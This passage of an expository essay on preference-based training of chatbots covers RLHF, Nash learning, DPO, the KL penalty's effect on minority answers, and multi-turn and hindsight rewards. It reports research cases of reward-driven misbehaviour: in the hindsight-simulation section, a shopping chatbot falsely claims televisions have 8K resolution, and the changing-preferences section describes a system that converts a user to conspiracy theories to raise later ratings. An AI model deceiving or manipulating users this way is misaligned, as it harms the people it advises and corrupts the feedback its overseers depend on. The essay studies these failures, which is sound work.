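| Method | Policy free to give any reply | Policy must stay near the starting model |
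|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | β/2 | β/2 |
| RLHF | At least β, at most a multiple of β² | At least exponential in β |

RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially, and for some ways of choosing which replies to compare it has no bound at all. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a mismatch between two sources of replies: those that annotators compare and those that the starting model writes. (Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.) If RLHF caps the scores and the two sources match, its distortion is at most a constant multiple of β, which is the best any method can do apart from the constant. If RLHF caps the scores but the sources differ, the distortion in a typical case grows roughly as βB, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities for a reply. B is about 3 if no reply is more than 20 times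 as likely from one source as from the other. The paper concludes that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The example of A, B and C suggests why a mismatch matters. If annotators often see C but the chatbot almost never writes it, C still determines which of A and B scores higher. Developers can reduce this risk by collecting comparisons of their own model's latest replies, though this costs more than reusing an old or public dataset.

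The newer result weakens the case against RLHF as a way to raise average utility, but the objections about near-duplicates and minorities remain. A method can come close to the best achievable average utility and still leave the students who need the Pell Grant without it.

### Training on comparisons directly

Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning in 2023. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two replies and estimates how likely people are to prefer one to the other. Training is a game between two policies. Each writes a reply to the same prompt, and the payoff is the estimated chance of being preferred. The goal is a policy π whose win rate against its most dangerous opponent is as high as possible:

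choose π to maximize the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

If a Condorcet winner exists, Nash learning always gives that reply, so it picks A in the example. It can also handle a Condorcet cycle, in which majority preferences form a loop. Suppose one third of annotators rank three replies A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Every annotator is consistent, but two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split in every comparison. A preference model can record the real majorities, and Nash learning then gives each reply a third of the time.

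A computer can use linear programming to solve the game exactly for one prompt and a short list of replies. A language model has too many possible replies for that, so developers approximate the solution by training the policy against earlier versions of itself. The opponent keeps changing, and each reply must be compared with others instead of being scored once. For eight sampled replies to a prompt, a reward model evaluates eight texts, while a preference model may have to evaluate 28 pairs.

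Researchers once also had a mathematical reason to avoid cycles. In *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, Makhijani and Ugander (2018) noted that all the recent models that allowed cycles were difficult to fit because their likelihood functions might have false peaks. Their own model gives each item several numbers instead of one. With three numbers per item, it can represent any win rates among three items. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) applies a similar idea to language models, representing each reply by a short list of numbers. Two replies can then be compared with very little arithmetic, without running a large network on every pair.

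In experiments, Nash learning has performed well on ordinary measures of quality. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, and a larger language model rated the summaries from their best versions above those from RLHF. A related method by Yue Wu and colleagues, *Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2024), trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 60,000 prompts with a small preference model as the judge. The trained model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 17.1 to 28.5 per cent. In each case, a single language model graded the results, so these tests can show that the method trains a capable model, but not that it handles disagreement among people better.

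Nash learning does not especially protect minorities either. In the original example, it gives everybody A, including the 45 per cent who rank it last of the three. If people's first, second and third choices give them satisfaction of 1, 0.5 and 0, average satisfaction is 0.55, compared with 0.725 under Borda's rule. Nash learning does worse here despite its better worst-case guarantee. Halpern and colleagues add that near-copies of a reply can affect the solution, although exact copies do not.

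### How often majorities run in a circle

The value of a method that handles cycles depends partly on how common they are. If three annotators each rank three replies at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6 per cent) contain a cycle. With very many annotators, the figure is about 8.8 per cent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when rankings are random in this way, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100 per cent exponentially fast as the number of replies grows.

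Real annotators do not choose at random. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and shared opinions make preference cycles rarer. A cycle also matters less if it involves only bad replies, because one reply may still beat all the others.

There is little evidence from actual choices. In 2001, the political scientist Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported a cycle in a poll about who should be Denmark's prime minister, which he presented as an unusual case. Bradley reported that his model usually fitted data on food and consumer products well, and that when it failed, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked. In one taste test with four versions of a product and 372 comparisons, his statistic for departures from the model was only 2.02, and one version beat the other three. But people probably agree more about food than about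 politics or religion.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* tests its method on preference cycles among AI replies, but its data can't show how often such cycles occur because the researchers constructed them. They took a public dataset called UltraFeedback and switched criteria between comparisons, for example judging one pair on honesty and the next on helpfulness. This produced test sets of 216 to 363 cases.

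Standard preference data are poorly suited to measuring how often cycles occur. To find a cycle, researchers need several people's opinions on all three pairs among the same three replies, and developers who pay for one label per pair do not have them. Researchers could count cycles in data like the Habermas Machine elections, where five people rank the same four statements. If cycles proved rare, one argument for Nash learning would be weaker, but the other objections to Bradley–Terry would still apply. In the example of A, B and C, the reward model's ranking contradicts the majority's preference even though there is no cycle.

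### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried to preserve some of the disagreement while using the same kind of data. Their method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single score. One version predicts a mean and a variance, and another predicts the probability of each of several score levels. A wide range suggests that something missing from the data, such as who is judging or by what standard, affects how people rate the reply.

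The researchers tested it on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged about half of the pairs on helpfulness and the rest on harmlessness. They mixed the two halves without giving the reward model labels to distinguish them. They then gave the model pairs of replies, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. They also measured how often the model and the annotators picked the same reply as more helpful when the prompts were harmless.

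| Reward model and training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Bradley–Terry, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Bradley–Terry, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Score levels, both, judged by average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, both, judged by low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from ranking replies by the bottom 1 per cent of the predicted range, so that a reply scored well only if it did well by both standards. When the researchers ranked replies by their average predicted score instead, the new model preferred the harmful reply more often than the ordinary model did. Using the bottom 1 per cent is close to the minimum rule, and developers make this value judgement openly when they choose the percentile. Such a low percentile might be a poor choice for other disagreements, because a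 reply that even a few people hate would rank low however useful it was to the rest.

The method also detected that the helpfulness and harmlessness data had been mixed. In the version with a mean and a variance, the text of the reply explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the mixed data. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that annotators are applying different standards. The experiment covered only reward models and did not test how a chatbot trained with the cautious scores would behave. The method requires little extra work or computation, since the annotators' task is unchanged and the network predicts only a few more numbers.

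### A separate reward for each group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, goes further and abandons the single reward for everybody. It groups annotators by their choices, fits a reward model to each group, and trains the chatbot to raise the average reward of whichever group is worst off. Group DRO similarly reduces the error of the worst-off group.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on language models with simulated groups that had different preferences. In one task, some users wanted positive film reviews and others wanted short ones. Compared with RLHF using a single reward, the method improved win rates by more than 16 per cent on average and by more than 33 per cent for minority groups, without making the majority worse off. The last result suggests that training on a single reward missed replies that would have pleased both groups, since a review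 can be positive and short. No method can satisfy both groups when every reply that suits one offends the other.

Dividing annotators into groups also requires more data than Bradley–Terry does. Developers can infer almost nothing about a person's group from a single anonymous choice, so they need several choices from each annotator and a record linking them. They must also decide how many groups to recognize. If they choose too few, a small minority is merged into a larger group, and that group's reward model again combines conflicting preferences by Borda score.

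## The KL penalty and the loss of minority answers

A reward model only scores replies. How often a chatbot gives each reply also depends on λ, the strength of the KL penalty. Changing λ can change whether a reply that 40 per cent of annotators prefer appears 40 per cent of the time or almost never.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a given prompt, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximizes

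Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]

where the sums run over all possible replies. The first sum is the average reward, and the second is the KL divergence from the starting model, π₀. To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/λ)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Writing the objective in terms of π* instead of π₀ gives

λ ln Z − λ Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π*(y)]

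The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence from π*, which is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*. The best policy is therefore π*, which multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(r(y)/λ) and rescales the results.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from settling on a single high-scoring reply. The penalty is also easy to compute, because the policy and the reference model already produce the probabilities it needs.

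### What λ does to a 60–40 split

Suppose replies A and B are equally likely at the start, and 60 per cent of people prefer A. The gap between their Bradley–Terry scores is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. After training, the odds of A against B are exp(ln 1.5/λ), or 1.5^(1/λ). With λ = 1 the odds are 1.5, and the policy gives A 60 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1 the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the policy gives A 98 per cent of the time.

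| Share of people who prefer A | A's probability, λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically set λ, the weight on the KL penalty, between 0.01 and 0.1. The paper attributes the lost variety to the KL penalty, which is slightly misleading, because with no penalty the best policy would give A every time, even if only 51 per cent of people preferred it. At the usual settings, the penalty is too weak to preserve the split.

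Developers usually tune λ for quality or stability, but it also determines how much of a minority view survives. Even Slocum and colleagues, who study minority views, set λ to 0.1 in one experiment because that improved performance. The effect of a given λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a developer doubles every reward score, λ = 1 has the effect that λ = 0.5 had before.

These percentages describe a policy that has reached the optimum. Developers often stop training earlier, which leaves the policy closer to the starting model.

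### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = λ ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + λ ln Z

Computing Z would mean adding up a term for every reply the model could possibly write. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the terms containing Z cancel:

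P(y over z) = σ(λ ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] − λ ln[π(z)/π₀(z)])

DPO adjusts the policy until this formula fits the annotators' choices as well as possible. The loss is again the logistic loss, but the scores now come from the language model itself. Developers no longer need to train a reward model, generate new replies during training or use reinforcement learning. Because DPO is designed to reach the same optimum as RLHF, λ has the same effect on the 60–40 split.

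Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as complex, often unstable and computationally expensive, and presented DPO as a simpler method that would lower the barrier to training models on human preferences. Later researchers explain its popularity in the same terms. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits it with making implementation much less complex and training more stable, and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls its simple objective the foundation of modern preference alignment. These researchers' views of DPO's appeal are weaker evidence than a developer's own account of choosing it.

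DPO also performed well, so convenience alone does not explain its popularity. In the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for RLHF with PPO. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) cite several later studies in which DPO did worse than training with a reward model, and say that it remains popular for small models because it needs little computation. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that DPO can learn only from preference data, while other methods can use any reward, including an automatic check of whether an answer is right.

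### When one reply wins every comparison

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2024), by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, identifies two assumptions behind RLHF. One is that a separate score for each reply can replace choices between two replies. The other is that a reward model stays accurate on new replies that the policy writes. DPO avoids the second assumption but keeps the first.

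The first assumption causes a problem when one reply wins every comparison. No finite score gap predicts a certain win, so the fit keeps improving as the gap grows, and the best policy never gives the losing reply, whatever the value of λ. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), most preferences are of this kind. Data preparation can also make preferences one-sided. If a developer records only the majority's choice, as Halpern and colleagues say many prominent systems do, the 60–40 split becomes 100–0 before training starts, and even λ = 1 cannot restore B.

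A separate reward model reduces this problem because in practice it does not fit every comparison perfectly. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that DPO, which has no separate reward model, loses this protection and may learn to give the same reply every time.

Azar's group proposed identity preference optimization (IPO), which replaces a reply's Bradley–Terry score with its Borda score. A Borda score cannot exceed 1, so the KL penalty always has some effect. If half the alternatives are A, half are B, and λ is 0.1, A's probability is 73 per cent when 60 per cent of people prefer it and 99.3 per cent when everybody does. IPO is no harder to compute than DPO because it mainly replaces the logistic loss with a squared error. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a small artificial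 experiment in which DPO overfitted the data and IPO could avoid doing so.

### When the starting model outweighs the annotators

The examples so far began with two equally likely replies. Suppose instead that the starting model gives A only 10 per cent of the time, though 60 per cent of people prefer it. With λ = 1, the trained policy gives A 14 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.1, it gives A 87 per cent of the time. A value of about 0.16 would produce the right share, 60 per cent, but the same value would produce 93 per cent from an even start, so no single λ works for both prompts.

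Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which the policy virtually disregards a minority's preferences. They attribute the collapse mainly to the starting model, and show that replacing the KL divergence with others from the same broad family does not remove that model's influence. They add in an appendix that a λ below 1 amplifies the majority.

They also looked for the problem in real models. When they drew two random replies from Llama-2-7B, the model usually gave one a far higher probability than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. They suggest that length may be responsible, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with every token. This weakens the evidence about minority views, because people can express one opinion in thousands of ways, and a model may express it often even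 if each exact wording has a tiny probability.

Their remedy replaces the penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability:

maximize Σ π(y) r(y) − Σ π(y) ln π(y)

The best policy then gives each reply a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which restores the 60–40 split whatever probabilities the starting model assigns. But those probabilities also kept replies close to normal text. Without them, the trained model sometimes wrote unnatural text, including a long string of the word "thank". Xiao and colleagues therefore used the bonus only for replies that were reasonably likely under the starting model, and kept the ordinary penalty for the rest.

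On Llama-2-7B with λ = 1, this version reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's, measured as KL divergence, from 2.23 to 1.57. But the average reply more than doubled in length, and perplexity rose from 4.82 to 5.64 (lower is better). Entropy, the measure of variety that the bonus was meant to raise, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

For smaller values of λ, Xiao and colleagues compared the policy with reward scores already divided by λ. At λ = 0.1, this division alone turns a 60–40 split into 98–2. Their experiments therefore test whether the method reduces the starting model's influence, but not whether it preserves minority answers when λ is low.

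### How much variety models lose

Several recent studies compare base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that have had post-training, the later stages that turn them into assistants. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) took 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and sampled ten answers to each question from both the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B. When answers with similar wording were grouped together, the base model averaged 9.26 groups per question and the assistant 3.58. All ten of the assistant's answers fell into one group for 28.5 per cent of questions, compared with 1 per cent for the base model.

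These figures may overstate the loss of ideas, because grouping by wording counts two phrasings of the same answer as different. Some of the lost variety may also have been wrong answers, because TruthfulQA questions have right answers.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) grouped answers by meaning instead, using open-ended requests from real users. The base version of Llama-3-8B was 3.15 times as diverse as the assistant version, but the assistant version scored 5.95 times as high for quality. If many of the base model's extra answers were bad, users lost less than the diversity figure suggests. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained on preferences produced more varied outputs than other models when only high-quality outputs were counted.

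### Other possible causes

None of these comparisons isolates the KL penalty, because post-training changes many things at once. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) measured the variety of outputs after each stage and found that they were already strikingly similar after supervised fine-tuning, before DPO or reinforcement learning. A low λ cannot have caused that similarity but could still add to it.

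The way developers adapt a model to a new subject can also make its answers less varied. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared five preference-training objectives on summarization, helpfulness and safety. Pseudo-labelling, which trains on machine-made labels for the new subject, greatly reduced the loss of performance there but made the outputs converge on a few forms.

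Annotators may also favour familiar text. If two stories are equally good but 55 per cent of annotators choose the more conventional one, a policy with λ = 0.1 would write it 88 per cent of the time. The low λ would magnify the annotators' bias, so a study that looked for a single cause could miss the combined effect.

Lost variety may not be the whole problem. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that models from several families predicted human behaviour less well after post-training. According to the paper, more predictable output probably doesn't explain this, since a model that merely exaggerated the most common human response should still identify that response at least as often as before.

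### Separating the penalty's two roles

Slocum and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the formula, because they changed the penalty and compared models that were otherwise trained alike. They observed that the KL penalty combines an entropy bonus, which rewards variety, with a charge for writing text that the starting model considers unlikely. A single λ sets the strength of both. Their method, soft preference learning, gives the bonus a strength a and the charge a strength b, so the best policy is proportional to

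π₀(y)^(b/a) exp(r(y)/a)

Setting a = b = λ gives the ordinary formula. Setting a to 1 and b to 0.1 stops the policy from amplifying the majority and limits the starting model's influence. The settings compare as follows in the example where 60 per cent of people prefer A.

| Setting | A's probability if it starts at 50% | If it starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 60% | 14% |
| λ = 0.1 | 98% | 87% |
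| a = 1, b = 0.1 | 60% | 55% |

The method also has a DPO version that requires choosing a second number but adds almost no computation. Developers therefore don't have to control both effects with one λ to keep training tractable.

The usual way to get more variety from a trained model is to raise its temperature, which evens out the probabilities of the next token. This soon produces nonsense, because each unlikely token makes it harder to continue the text sensibly. Slocum and colleagues' method instead evens out the probabilities of whole replies. They trained versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and compared them on nine pairs of quality and variety measures. On all nine, their method gave better trade-offs than DPO with a raised temperature, though quality still fell when they pushed variety far enough.

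The effect on mathematics depended on how hard the problems were. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard school problems, the new method did 10 per cent better than DPO when both had 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result. A varied model is more likely to try an unusual approach that works, but this helps only if somebody can tell which attempt is correct.

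### Fitting several reward models

Another way to preserve disagreement is to fit several reward models, each with its own ranking of the replies. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of reward models pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the weighted share of models that rank one reply higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. In the 60–40 example, models with 60 per cent of the total weight would rank A higher and the rest would rank B higher.

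Developers would then train a separate policy on each reward model. They could show users several answers, let each user pick a policy, or choose a policy at random according to the weights. With random choice, the minority answer, B, would still appear 40 per cent of the time at a low λ, even if each policy always gave the answer its reward model scores highest.

Finding a perfectly calibrated collection of reward models is NP-hard, even for a single prompt when the developer knows every annotator share exactly. An approximately calibrated collection can be small, because the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. In practice, Halpern and colleagues fit one reward model, measure the remaining error, fit the next model to that error and repeat. Each added model requires another round of fine-tuning, so compute grows in proportion to the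 number of models.

The method works without records of who made each choice, but it requires several opinions on each pair, which many datasets lack. It also cannot identify the real groups behind the disagreement, because infinitely many mixtures of people could produce the same shares.

On four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to match the split in annotators' preferences better than any single model that always picks a winner. This is a weak comparison, because a single Bradley–Terry model also predicts probabilities and could in principle predict a 60 per cent share for A exactly. The experiments used the reward models to choose among 100 sampled replies, so the results do not show how fully trained chatbots would behave.

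Convenience shaped this remedy too. Halpern and colleagues say they defined calibration, mainly for tractability, by how the reward models rank replies rather than by how often the trained policies give each reply. They chose squared error for "analytical convenience".

### When variety is wanted

Matching the share of annotators who prefer each answer is a reasonable goal for a model that simulates a survey. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80. Variety is also useful in fiction. Slocum and colleagues found that a DPO model kept giving its fictional doctors the same name.

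Giving answers in proportion to how many people believe them is a bad goal for questions of fact. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but should not repeat it in half of its answers. Nor should a model reproduce annotators' mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagreed 37 per cent of the time in a dataset they used, and that much of this disagreement is probably noise, which favouring the majority helps to remove.

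Political questions are harder because a chatbot that picks a view at random, in proportion to its support, gets the overall shares right but still gives each user only one side. A reply that explains both views may serve everyone better, and a policy that always gives that reply produces less varied answers but still includes both views. Halpern and colleagues accept that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues, but warn that neutral wording can hide a bias and that frequent refusals make a system less useful.

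A single λ sharpens a split over a fact, a synonym or a tax policy by the same rule. The mathematics allows λ to differ between prompts, because the best policy is derived one prompt at a time and Z still cancels in DPO. A developer could use a low λ for arithmetic and a higher one for short stories with hardly any extra computation, but someone would have to decide which questions have one right answer.

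## Rewarding one reply at a time

The reward model scores a chatbot's reply based only on that reply and what came before it, though the conversation may run for another twenty turns and the user may act on the advice weeks later. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that standard RLHF generally optimizes the reward for the next reply rather than for the whole conversation.

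### Why the reward stops at the reply

Convenience probably explains much of the practice of rewarding one reply at a time. An annotator can compare two replies as soon as they have read them. Comparing two conversations requires someone to have them first, and comparing their consequences requires waiting for those consequences to occur.

A score for one reply also makes it clear what to change. If a user rates a ten-reply conversation 2 out of 5, the rating doesn't show which reply went wrong, and a training algorithm may need many more conversations to identify it.

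Single-reply training also doesn't need anyone to play the user. Developers can take prompts from old conversations and score new replies to them, but an old conversation can't show what the user would have written after a different reply. Training on how the conversation continues after a new reply therefore requires live people or a simulated user. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) call it costly and impractical to collect several continuations of each conversation from real people during training.

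Developers who reward single replies use a person's immediate judgement of a reply as a proxy for how the exchange turns out for that person. Social media companies use a similar proxy when they rank posts by predicted clicks and likes, and OpenAI used one when it trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up ratings.

### When a guess beats a question

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant for a letter to their landlord about a broken boiler. There is a 60 per cent chance that the tenant wants a friendly reminder and a 40 per cent chance that they want a formal complaint. The assistant can guess and write the reminder, or it can ask whether the tenant has already reported the problem. The final result scores 10 points if the tenant gets the right letter at once, 9 if they get it after answering a question, and 5 if they have to notice a wrong guess and explain what they meant.

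| | Guess | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who prefer it on reading | 70% | 30% |
| Final value if the tenant wants a reminder | 10 | 9 |
| Final value if the tenant wants a complaint | 5 | 9 |
| Average final value | 8 | **9** |

Asking gives the better result on average, but the guess wins the comparison because it looks like finished work. If the two replies start out equally likely and λ is 0.1, RLHF's best policy guesses more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If the assistant were more than 80 per cent sure which letter the tenant wanted, however, guessing would give the better result on average.

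Wu and colleagues describe a similar case from their experiments. A simulated user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. One model wrote it immediately and added steps the user had not requested, such as removing common words. The user objected, but the final program was still wrong. Another model first asked what the user wanted, and its final program passed every test. A language model then judged the two opening replies for helpfulness and rated the first model's reply higher.

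### Simulating the rest of the conversation

The *CollabLLM* project page argues that a clarifying question deserves a reward if it improves the conversation later, even though standard RLHF might penalize it for providing no immediate information. To estimate that later benefit, Wu and colleagues have a second language model play the user. It answers the reply, the assistant responds, and the two continue for a set number of turns. The value of the original reply is the average, over several such simulations, of

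task success + engagement − length penalty

Task success measures how close the final result comes to a reference answer. A language model scores engagement between 0 and 1, and the length penalty grows with the amount of text up to a maximum of 1. Another weighted sum combines these three measures, so a more engaging conversation can make up for a worse result. The researchers then use PPO or DPO to make replies with higher values more likely.

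They looked two turns ahead and ran three simulations per reply. Scoring one reply can therefore take six messages from the simulated user, six more replies from the assistant and an assessment of three conversations, whereas a reward model evaluates one text. But developers don't have to pay human annotators or train a reward model.

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and tested it with simulated users. The table compares one trained version with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions. The figures in brackets are the thousands of tokens the model wrote per conversation.

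| Task | Original | Prompted to ask | Trained on simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (similarity to a target text) | 32.2 (2.49) | 35.0 (2.18) | 36.8 (2.00) |
| Code (share passing tests) | 9.3% (1.59) | 11.0% (1.51) | 13.0% (1.31) |
| Hard maths (share correct) | 11.0% (3.40) | 12.5% (2.90) | 16.5% (2.37) |

Wu and colleagues summarize these results as an 18.5 per cent average improvement over the prompted model. That figure is relative, and the largest gain, in maths, amounts to four more correct answers per hundred. They also report a 46.3 per cent gain in how interactive the conversations were, but this is weaker evidence because the training reward included a score for engagement.

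The researchers also isolated the effect of looking ahead. On the document task, they trained models on the same mixture of success, engagement and length, but measured it immediately after the reply. Those models did worse than the ones trained with simulated turns.

The simulated user's behaviour also affects what the assistant learns. Wu and colleagues told the simulated user to make vague requests at first and to give details when the assistant asked for them. Asking questions works well with such a user, and the trained model learned to ask many. In a separate test on questions about short stories, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16 per cent for the original model. But it answered only 72 per cent of the clear questions directly, down from 90 per cent. If fewer than about a third of users' questions are ambiguous, the trained model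 chooses wrongly between asking and answering more often than the original.

The trained model still did better than the original when real people used it. In a study, 201 online workers each wrote a document with one of the three assistants, and the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time spent by 10.4 per cent. One participant complained that the original model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that the trained model asked for information they had already given. The study may have favoured an assistant that asks questions, because participants had to complete at least eight exchanges and the instructions encouraged them to answer the assistant's questions, whereas someone in a hurry might have less patience.

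Other developers can now try the method without building the simulation themselves, using scripts from nano-verl's *Recipe*, a page in the documentation of a library for training language models. The scripts are not evidence that any company has used the method in a released assistant.

### Judging advice after seeing the outcome

Bad advice may cause harm after the conversation ends. Someone who rates advice immediately is partly predicting how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences that prediction. Training can therefore raise the rating either by improving the outcome or by making the person too optimistic.

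Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried to remove the second possibility. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, a simulated user talks to a chatbot and makes a decision, such as buying a television. A language model then simulates the consequences, for example by revealing whether the television has the resolution the user needed. The evaluator judges the chatbot's service only after this step.

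Liang and colleagues argue that this helps even if the simulation contains mistakes, because the chatbot's words can't change what the simulation shows. This is a good argument against training on predictions that the chatbot can distort. But the chatbot can still influence what the user buys, so if the simulation makes most purchases look better than they are, training could reward the chatbot for talking people into buying.

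The researchers tested the method on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each case the chatbot could see a table of three options with their prices and features, while the user had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored the user's decision as follows:

- 0 for choosing nothing
- −1 for choosing an option that fails the user's requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

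If the cheapest suitable television costs $800 and the user pays $1,000 for another suitable one, the score is 0.8. Liang and colleagues call this score true utility.

A large language model acted as the evaluator, making 10,000 comparisons per task for training. When the evaluator judged the shopping chatbot immediately after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution. When the evaluator saw simulated outcomes before judging, satisfaction and true utility both rose, and the chatbot said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

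Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted returns as regret.

| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
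| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings of the two chatbots were almost identical, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest one. By Liang and colleagues' measure, people who used the less honest chatbot would have been better off, on average, buying nothing.

This is strong evidence that the timing of the judgement changed how the chatbot behaved, since both chatbots started from the same model. The size of the effect elsewhere is less clear, because the study used ten scenarios with replies written in advance, and the researchers gave participants their shopping requirements. Simulation may also be unnecessary for a task like this, since an evaluator who could see the product table would immediately catch a false claim about resolution. Hindsight should be more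 useful for advice that nobody can check in advance, such as which course to take, but those outcomes are also harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may fail when consequences unfold over many stages.

### When the user's wishes change

Wu et al. and Liang et al. fixed the user's goal before the conversation began, so their assistants could not do better by changing it. Real people change their minds, and an assistant can influence how. If training rewards users' later satisfaction, an assistant may gain by making them easier to satisfy.

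Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can show him some or do nothing. He rates the first showing −100, but he then becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates each later showing 100. Doing nothing earns 10 at each step if he has never become a conspiracy theorist.

| Steps counted | Total if it always shows them | Total if it never does |
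|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | **10** |
| 2 | 0 | **20** |
| 3 | **100** | 30 |

A system that optimizes reward over only one or two steps leaves Bob alone, but one that optimizes over three or more converts him. This is a reason besides convenience to reward single replies, since training that counts only the next reply can't favour a plan whose benefits come only several turns later.

A short horizon does not prevent all harmful influence, since one flattering reply can win approval immediately. Clickbait also gets attention now but reduces trust later, so a system may avoid it only if it counts later steps. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

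Systems can also end up optimizing over a long horizon without anybody intending it. Suppose a video site always recommends the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and keeps retraining its prediction model on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, under simplified conditions, the site ends up with the same policy as if it had planned whole sessions in advance.

They compare eight objectives for an AI system whose user may change. Each gives a different answer to the question of whose judgement counts.

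| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Can favour making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Ignores objections they had earlier |
| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Can hold them to wishes they have outgrown |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping them develop in better ways |
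| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how they change | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Still allows flattery and clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person, such as a fully informed one | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, all of which must find the AI at least as good as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

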